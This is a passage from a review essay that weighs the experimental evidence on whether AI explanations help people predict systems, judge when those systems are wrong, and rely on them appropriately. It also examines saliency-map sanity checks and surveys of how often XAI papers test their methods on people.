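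Fifteen participants got no explanation. Another 15 saw Whisper's written transcript of the French, and the last 15 saw highlighting on words that another program had marked as errors. Their average scores were:

| Explanation | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.60 | 30.00 | 71.00 | 46.87 |
| Transcript | 34.00 | 56.67 | 54.20 | 49.80 |
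| Highlighted errors | 41.75 | 34.14 | 43.00 | 38.53 |

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are the more effective explanation. The overall advantage of about three points is weak evidence for this, because the benefit came entirely from people with intermediate French. A transcript lets them see that the system got a word wrong, which they might not notice by ear. People with basic French presumably couldn't make much use of it, and Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each cell of the table represents only four to seven people. Han and colleagues report tests of the differences between explanations only for the intermediate group, who did significantly better with a transcript than with no explanation.

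The highlighted errors led to the most correct answers, 70.0 per cent against 64.6 per cent without an explanation, but also the lowest score. People often replaced any sentence with highlighting in it, whether or not the error mattered. Like the bars in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting gave people something to act on without requiring them to understand the system. Counting only correct answers would have made it look like the best explanation, although a participant could have got every answer right by replacing every sentence and learned nothing. The highlighting program also had a correct English text to compare with, which ordinary users would not have.

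Participants with intermediate or fluent French generally improved with practice, learning to react to unnatural wording and unclear audio. They were much worse at using the topic, although they knew that every passage would be about either sports or science, and Whisper tended to translate the sports passages worse. A plain statement that the system is worse at sports might have been a useful addition to either explanation.

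People sometimes understand an explanation but still can't use it to predict what a system will do. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, scored what people wrote about a tic-tac-toe program like the one in *Loss in Value*. For example, they gave 15 points for noticing that the program ignored its opponent's moves and subtracted 15 for claiming that it could learn. People who used redesigned explanations averaged 129.06 points, compared with 109.12 for those who used the originals, but did not make better predictions.

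The improvement in the written descriptions is uncertain. Hamid and colleagues got p = .0489 with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about .098, which is not significant. Even a real improvement might not have helped people predict the program's moves. People who used the redesigned version more often wrote that the program picks the move with the highest score. This is true, but to predict the next move, they needed to know which square would get the highest score, and the new scores appeared only after the program had moved.

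### When to expect gains, and how to test for them

On current evidence, an explanation is most likely to improve prediction when people can see it as they predict and it gives information about the specific case. Lasting gains seem more likely if the explanation points out a simple pattern that people had overlooked and can apply themselves. Language models' explanations of their own answers fit this fairly well, because in Hong and Roth's study they helped people when they stated a criterion that the model also used for the next question. But no experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

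Popowski and colleagues' feeds would be a good place to test this theory. A researcher could choose some algorithms that fail only because the idea behind them is unfamiliar, some that fail only because they combine several ideas, and some that are merely noisy. Some participants would get no explanation, some would see one during practice, and some would keep it in view throughout. If the theory is right, a short explanation should help greatly with the unfamiliar ideas, less with the combinations and hardly at all with the noise. Another group should get explanations from the wrong cases. If they improved as much as participants given the correct explanations, the benefit would have come from paying closer attention rather than from the explanations' content.

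The test questions would need to be chosen more carefully than usual. For a feed that ranks by likes, they should include pairs in which the post with more likes has fewer replies, so that people who think the feed ranks by replies answer incorrectly. Predicting a system's output is also a different task from noticing its errors. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which explanations could make people worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

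The groups must also be large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent between two separate groups, a researcher needs about 1,470 answers from each, and more if answers from the same person tend to be alike. Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after, which needs fewer answers, but they had only 179 to 320 for each comparison. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to test designs cheaply, but say that only real people can settle the question.

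Finally, participants should return a week later and predict new cases without the explanations. If they still predicted better than people who had studied only examples, the explanations would have improved their mental models. If the advantage disappeared without the explanations, as it did on the forest data, they would only have been reading the answers from the explanations.

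## Whether explanations help people judge when a system is wrong

A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the bank's network, but he rarely has to predict what it will recommend, because the recommendation is already on his screen. These are different skills, because someone who can predict which applicants the network will approve may not know when it is wrong. A colleague with no idea how the network works might still catch some of its mistakes because she knows the local employers and can tell that an applicant's job is safer than it looks on paper.

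### Two ways to misuse advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows wrong advice, and under-reliance when someone rejects right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An explanation that simply makes people more willing to accept advice reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance. Whether they make better decisions as a result depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the officer makes yes/no decisions with a system that is right in a share $p$ of cases. He accepts a share $a$ of its right recommendations and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Since rejecting a wrong recommendation gives him the right answer,

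$$\text{share of correct decisions} = p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - b)$$

Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time and a person accepts 70 per cent of both its correct and its incorrect advice. The person then decides correctly in $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62$ per cent of cases. If explanations persuade them to accept 90 per cent of both, their accuracy rises to 74 per cent, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. With a system that is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 46 to 42 per cent. To find out whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers therefore have to measure how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice separately.

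### What the pooled experiments show

Most experiments report only how many decisions people got right. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 such studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between fixed options, for example when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's advice, and some saw the advice with an explanation.

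The studies used different tasks and scales, so Haag converted each result into a standardised effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average score with explanations} - \text{average score in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of people's scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means 5 more correct decisions out of 100.

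| Advice with explanations compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with advice and explanations scores higher than about 70 per cent of people who work alone. An effect of 0.09 means that the same person scores higher than about 54 per cent of people who have the advice without explanations. No difference would be 50 per cent, so most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice.

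Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for instance, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. In the 17 low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05, which is not statistically significant. He was fairly lenient, since he still rated a study low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

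Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached much the same result in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that explainable systems improved people's performance overall, but found no effect from adding explanations to predictions. They had only nine articles, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's.

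The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, in which Haag included anchors. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Haag suspects that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. Someone who has to sort cases quickly, for instance, may have little use for hypothetical changes to the input.

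Haag's averages exclude experiments in which people predicted the system's output, and experiments that showed explanations only after a task to help people learn for the next one. The analysis does not include any measure of people's mental models. He also could not account for each system's accuracy, because too few studies reported it. Part of the small gain might therefore come from people accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, as in the example of the loan officer.

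Some individual experiments suggest that explanations do not help people judge when a system is wrong. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged reviews and answered law school questions with an AI system's help. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results as showing that highlighting important words made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. It also cites a large study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2021), in which visual explanations did not enable people to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021), whose two experiments Haag included, gave people anchor rules for predictions about income and reoffending. People already followed the system more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the rules did not change this.

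### Explanations that make a faulty system look competent

Sieker and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a fault that should be easy to notice. Their systems answered questions about pictures and gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. For half of the items, the researchers gave the system a grey version of the picture, but participants saw the original in colour and did not know that the system's version was grey. The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the grey one.

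One question was what season a picture showed. Given the colour version, a system correctly answered "summer". Given the grey version, it answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The grey version had no colour information, so the system had presumably guessed "green" because trees usually are.

Of the 160 participants, 80 saw only the answers and 80 also saw the explanations. Participants rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5 after each item. The table gives simple averages for grey pictures only, across the four combinations of system and picture collection.

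| Ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People who saw explanations rated the system higher on everything, including recognising colours, which it could not do at all with these pictures. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence. The evidence for this is strongest in the first row. The higher ratings for shapes may be partly deserved, because the system could still recognise shapes in a grey picture. Explanations also slightly widened the gap between colour and shape ratings, so they may have helped people a little in locating the fault.

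The experiment provides less evidence about mental models that people build up over time, because each participant saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, and had no chance to get to know any one of them. The systems were also small by current standards. One combined CLIP with a reduced version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Today's language models write far more fluently, which could make the illusion stronger. Hong and Roth's results with GPT-4 are at least consistent with this, because its explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

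### First impressions

When people use a single system for longer, their early experience of it biases what they think later, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Students used the tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed eight rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and the other four things it often got wrong.

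The 110 students included in the results all checked the same rules. About half started with the rules that showed the tool's strengths, and the rest started with those that showed its weaknesses. In each group, about half also saw explanations, which included the parts of the video the tool had used and its confidence in each object it detected.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. The group with the more accurate picture of the tool's strengths therefore made worse decisions, which can happen because knowing what a system does well does not protect people from its errors. The two groups had about the same understanding of what the tool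 did badly.

Explanations did not significantly reduce the mistakes, and they did not help students predict whether the tool would match a given picture to a search. Students who had seen explanations predicted 59.9 per cent of these results correctly, against 60.1 per cent for the others, but they were significantly more confident in their predictions. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have given these students a false sense of understanding.

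People can believe they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied this illusion in users of explainable AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a later study of professionals who could delegate work to an AI system, cites their work as evidence that explanations can cause errors in reasoning. A loan officer who has read many lists of SHAP scores may feel that he knows the network well, and so might not check a doubtful refusal.

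Nourani and colleagues recommend controlling what new users see first. A bank could start its loan officer on cases that the network handles well, so that he learns its strengths, and include some of its mistakes with a fuller explanation of what went wrong. They did not test this kind of training, but Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a control task.

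### Explanations that change what people look for

The harm in these examples comes from too much trust, but explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. This happened in an experiment that resembled the loan officer's work. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 online participants played an investment game for money. An investor with 10 units could keep them or lend them to a borrower, ending up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if he did not. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study. The investor saw ten facts about each borrower, including how patient, agreeable and competitive he was.

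Participants first made ten decisions without help. For the next 20, one group saw an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and the other saw both the prediction and LIME scores for each fact. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again, without help. The table shows the share of decisions that earned the most money.

| Group | First ten, no help | Next 20, with help | First ten again, no help |
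|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

With explanations, people did worse than with predictions alone, and worse than they had done by themselves. The loss came mainly from very competitive borrowers. Participants already distrusted them at the start, more than they should have, and the LIME scores showed that competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment. When the system nevertheless predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to invest in 46.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for people without. This is under-reliance. (Haag's summary of the experiment blames over-reliance on wrong predictions, which does not fit these figures.)

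The explanations could have done this damage even if they were true. The system's prediction already reflected competitiveness, so anyone who marked a borrower down again for being competitive counted the same fact twice. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a SHAP list. If the network recommends accepting an applicant even though her short time in her job lowered her score by 20 points, he may notice the 20 points and refuse her.

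The last column of the table suggests that the explanations also changed people's mental models of borrowers, since the effect persisted after the explanations were removed. But the change was selective. Participants had relied most on agreeableness, which the LIME scores showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while they could see the scores, then went back to relying on it. They kept what they had learned about competitiveness, which agreed with what they already believed.

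A second experiment found similar behaviour in 153 property experts who estimated asking prices for German apartments. Before and after the main task, they stated how much they thought features such as a balcony added to the price per square metre. Experts who saw SHAP values changed these beliefs by 299 euros on average, while those who saw only predictions changed them by 165 euros, about as much as experts who received no help. SHAP values influenced experts about 50 per cent more when they pointed in the same direction as the expert's earlier belief. Bauer and colleagues found no such difference for beliefs held with little confidence, which supports their view that confirmation bias is the cause.

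Neither group of participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so the investors could not discover that many competitive borrowers do repay. This limits what the experiment shows about people who see the results of their decisions.

### Judging one's own ability before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is to make people think about a case before they see the system's answer. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which participants had to decide whether to do each task themselves or hand it to an AI system, without seeing any of its predictions until the end. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted asking prices for apartments. In the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether people would repay loans.

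In half of the conditions, people could see a global explanation before they started. It included three examples and plots showing how each feature generally affected the system's predictions. People who saw it judged their own ability more accurately, handed over more tasks to the system, and chose better which ones to hand over. The improvement appeared mainly among people who found that the system's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer who has always ignored whether an applicant is a new customer may start to doubt his judgment of new customers when he learns that the network gives this factor great weight.

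This is one of the more encouraging results, because the participants were professionals and were randomly assigned to see the explanation or not. It contrasts with the result of the investment game, where people saw local explanations while they decided. But the benefit came from what participants learned about themselves, since their understanding of the AI system did not change. The experiments also did not test whether people can spot a wrong prediction, because nobody saw the predictions in time to reject them. If the system had been worse than the professionals, greater willingness to hand over work could have done harm.

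### Explanations that people can check

An explanation may reveal errors better if it gives people a way to check the answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. For some participants, the system explained its answer with pictures of other meals whose fat content was known. According to Haag, who included the study, these examples helped people detect the system's errors. People who saw the examples also did better than people who saw only the system's answer, and both groups did better than people without support.

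This is probably because anyone can compare two plates of food. If the system judges a salad to be fatty and supports this with pictures of fried chicken, the user can see that the comparison is poor. Users can't check a highlighted word or a SHAP score this way, because they don't know which word or score would be right. However, Sieker and colleagues' results suggest that being able to check is not always enough. Their participants could see in the picture whether the grass was dry, but they still gave the system more credit when it offered a reason.

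The loan officer would find checking harder than either group would, since no fact on the application form settles whether someone will repay. Seeing similar past applicants could help him if the bank also told him which of them had repaid. He could then judge whether the network's comparison was sensible, but he would still have to predict whether the current applicant would repay.

### Learning from outcomes

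The most optimistic reading of the evidence is that researchers have mostly tested people who had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only ten studies had any condition in which people learned the correct answer.

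Vaccaro and colleagues had used a stricter standard than Haag. They compared people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. If a person scores 70 per cent alone, the system scores 80 and the two together score 77, the advice has helped the person, but the bank would do better to let the system decide. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this.

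Berger and colleagues then separated the studies by whether participants received feedback. When people saw explanations but did not learn the correct answers, the person and system together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed better by 0.30, although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

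This makes sense if an explanation works as a clue whose meaning people have to learn. A list of scores doesn't show whether a recommendation is right. But after seeing many outcomes, a loan officer might notice that the network tends to be wrong when nearly all the points come from a single feature. He could then use the explanation to decide when to overrule it.

The evidence for this account is still thin. Only 24 results come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. In three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned over time to side with a better-performing system, but only when the task gave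 them informative signals about when to do so.

Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, and in lending it is neither. A loan may take years to go bad, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The officer can therefore learn from the network's mistaken acceptances but hardly ever from its mistaken refusals. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants the network would refuse and show the officer what happened, but it would lose money on some of those loans. It would be cheaper to train the officer on old applications from a period when the bank accepted more people, provided that those applicants resemble the ones he sees now.

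## Whether explainable AI works as an empirical discipline

Haag could pool 33 studies because other researchers had tested explanations on people. Critics of XAI say such tests are the exception. They also complain that researchers support new methods with hand-picked examples, and that results do not build on one another. If the critics are right, the bank's developer can't tell good explanation methods from bad ones by reading the papers that introduced them.

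### Convincing pictures

Suppose a saliency map, like those Rudin criticised, highlights the ears in a picture of a cat. Most viewers will conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such a map gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They think researchers rely too much on this feeling and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, which a result could prove wrong.

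Researchers who choose pictures for publication may unintentionally favour the convincing ones. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already have in mind. A general claim also covers more models and inputs than anyone could check by inspecting pictures.

An example can also mislead when nobody has hand-picked it. Suppose one unit in a network responds most strongly to pictures of random static, like an untuned television. Software that generates the unit's "ideal" picture may produce a plain grey square. An accurate description of a unit also may not show that the unit matters. In 2017 researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable. Others later switched the unit off, and the network could still tell almost as well.

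### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a way to catch maps that only look like explanations. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Their main test works as follows:

1. They make a saliency map of a picture with the trained network.
2. They replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
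3. They do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. They measure how similar each new map is to the original. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A second test trains a new network on pictures whose labels have been shuffled. The network can memorise over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a doctor's software produced the same map of a CT scan after being retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

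| Method | What the map shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would change the output | Passed |
| GradCAM | Which regions contribute to the output, judged from a late layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
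| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The gradient (or an average of gradients) multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |

One test picture showed a junco, a small bird. With the two methods in the last row, viewers could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation, although the scores had changed greatly. A four-pixel picture shows how this can happen. The first two pixels are black background, with a value of zero, and the other two belong to the bird.

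| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| **Gradient times input, trained** | **0** | **0** | **2.7** | **−1.6** |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| **Gradient times input, random** | **0** | **0** | **−1.8** | **1.6** |

If the map shows only the size of each score, both networks highlight pixels 3 and 4 and rank all four pixels the same way. The rank correlation is 1, even though one network cannot recognise birds. The bird's shape comes from the picture, because a pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever it is multiplied by. If the map keeps the signs, the two networks give opposite signs to both highlighted pixels. In a real picture, random signs agree about half the time, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation of the signed scores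 fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures looked very similar to those of Guided Backpropagation. An outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer has no reason to suspect that the network contributed almost nothing to the outline.

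### Disputes about the test

Later researchers questioned what it means for a saliency method to fail a sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that each picture in a standard collection of handwritten digits contains nothing but the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so the two maps could look alike even if the saliency method were perfect.

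Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put a photograph from one group of subjects, such as an espresso, next to one from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. It therefore passed the test of whether an explanation depends on the model, as did the plain gradient. They rely largely on example maps, a practice Leavitt and Morcos warn about, but here a viewer knows in advance which object the map should highlight. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation method must depend on the model, but conclude that a careful version of the test may be too easy to pass to show which methods are better.

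Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the scores vary within each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far they vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01, two identical maps get $2.01/2.01 = 1$. Two maps of unrelated static get $0.01/2.01$, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh static every time would therefore get an almost perfect score, because its maps would always change. Gradient maps are themselves rather noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

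Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass behind a golfer, no layer above them can respond to it either, so the map should still mark the grass as unimportant. This is a good reason not to expect the map to change completely halfway through the test, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation gives much the same map when every layer is random.

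Binder and colleagues developed both arguments to explain a result that surprised them. They blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this measure, although it does far worse in the randomisation test. They also cite work in which Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if researchers keep the signs, which is consistent with the four-pixel example.

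The randomisation test is still useful as a warning. If a map barely changes when the network's learned weights are randomised, the developer should find out why before using it to look for faults. But passing the test proves little, because random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to maps from a new kind of image model and finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It goes too far in concluding from this that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

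The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

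*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that hypotheses are more often falsifiable in causal and mechanistic work, where researchers intervene in networks, though only weakly to moderately so. To test a claim about a fault properly, a developer would need to identify a part of the network that plays a stable role, predict what changing it will do, and state clearly what would count as failure.

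The complaint about chosen examples was therefore a fair criticism of much of the work on saliency maps. But XAI researchers discovered the problem themselves with an experiment that was easy to run, and others then found faults in that experiment, as should happen in an empirical discipline.

### Counting tests on people

A saliency map can pass every technical test without helping anyone. Several surveys have counted how often researchers check whether their methods help people, and the results differ widely.

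The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian for three months on a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The search returned 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, of which 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. Suh and colleagues read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported testing the method on people. That is 54 per cent of the 237 and 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

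The higher figures come from leading conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of the 617 papers they examined. Nauta and colleagues surveyed about 300 papers and, according to Suh and colleagues, found that one in five included an evaluation with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone.

| Survey | Papers covered | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
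| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Smaller samples from a computer-vision and a language-technology conference in 2025 | 19% and 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 papers from leading AI conferences | About 20% |

The 0.7 per cent is a minimum. A paper counted as a possible human test only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" and "participants" were not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" and used none of the other phrases. It would also miss any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues read none of the roughly 18,000 papers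 without a matching phrase, and all of them are counted as untested in the percentage.

Another survey suggests that Suh and colleagues missed many papers with tests on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which did include "user study" and "participant" among its search terms, found 97 such papers at just nine conferences in five years. It is hard to believe that the whole literature produced only 128 in a decade. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true figure were ten times theirs, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their claims.

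The 11 per cent figure has a different weakness. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about each paper, including whether it claimed to have conducted a user study. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few answers checked, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Errors matter most when the feature being counted is rare. If the model had wrongly answered "yes" for one in twenty of the papers without a user study, and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 6 per cent instead of 11. But this was one of the easier questions, and the share was between 9 and 11 per cent in all six conference programmes, the latest from 2025.

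The 617 papers also include none from conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers test explanations on people more often. One defence of the field is that machine-learning researchers invent the methods and others test them. This defence works for LIME and SHAP, which many later experiments have examined, but less well for the many new methods that nobody outside the original team ever tests.

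The surveys' counts of tests don't measure the quality of those tests. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many papers, researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously bad ones. Such questions measure satisfaction at best. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on measured understanding. Running more experiments would not be enough by itself, since the studies with a high risk of bias in Haag's analysis reported larger effects.

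Some research doesn't need a test on lay users. The team that studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, could check its account against the network itself. Suh and colleagues accept that human tests are probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to find principles that experts in the subject can check directly, though they think such papers are a small minority. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise direct their criticism at methods meant to help people. Scientific work of this kind can skip tests on users, but it must still make falsifiable claims. Researchers who call their circuits "easy to understand" are making a claim about people and should test it.

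The true share of papers with user tests is uncertain, but none of the surveys in the table found more than about one in five. A much smaller survey by Wells and Bednarz, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user tests in 8 of 25 papers. These shares are low for a field whose methods are supposed to help people. Most of the papers do test something. The language model classified 56 per cent of the 617 papers as claiming to have tested faithfulness, but that doesn't measure whether anyone understands the model being explained any better.

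### Whether results accumulate

Two explanation methods often give different accounts of the same output. Krishna and colleagues studied this in 2022 and called it the disagreement problem. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) summarises how methods can differ. Two methods may pick different features as the most important, rank the same features differently, or disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

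Two methods can disagree in this way without either being wrong, because they can answer different questions. If an applicant earns less than average, a line fitted to the model near her case may give income a positive coefficient, because more income would raise her score. SHAP may give income a negative value, because it compares her with the average applicant. An applicant who sees both results without being told about this difference will be confused.

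Other disagreements are harder to excuse. Bove and colleagues note that different programs can calculate Shapley values in different ways, and that one method's results can depend heavily on its settings. The developer may therefore learn little from a study of "SHAP" about the version she has installed. A bank that wanted to defend an unfair decision could also try several methods and show the applicant the explanation that made the bank look best.

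Researchers could settle many of these cases if they stated exactly what each method should achieve. But 77 per cent of the 617 papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, while only 11 per cent claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability. The 11 per cent figure makes the field look vaguer than it is, because a paper can state its aim clearly in words. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that a definition need not be mathematical. They praise research on counterfactual explanations for its precise aim, which is to find the smallest change that would alter the output, and anyone can check whether a method has done this.

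About 74 per cent of the papers compared their work with existing methods, but researchers can build on these comparisons only if they agree on the measure. Guided Backpropagation was among the worst methods in the randomisation test and among the better ones when researchers blurred the picture. A developer who reads both results still doesn't know whether to use it, and researchers who propose a new method can choose whichever test suits them.

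Srinivas (2026) goes further in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal commentary on the paper he wrote with Moshkovitz and others. He is unsure whether XAI has made any meaningful progress. In 2023 he helped organise a workshop specifically for applications of XAI, and he recalls that few of the submitted papers described any. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which 76 per cent of papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit. But the survey question also counted benefits such as finding misleading correlations in an experiment, which is much easier than improving work at a bank or a factory.

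One defence is that methods often come before theory. Engineers built successful deep networks long before anyone could explain why they worked so well, and there is still no full theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those engineers could at least measure their progress. Researchers in computer vision competed for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could see which network made fewer mistakes. XAI has no comparable measure. This reply is convincing, but the field probably needs several benchmarks rather than one, because the applicant, the loan officer and the developer need different things from an explanation. Srinivas himself attributes some of the trouble to the field's youth.

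### What practitioners report

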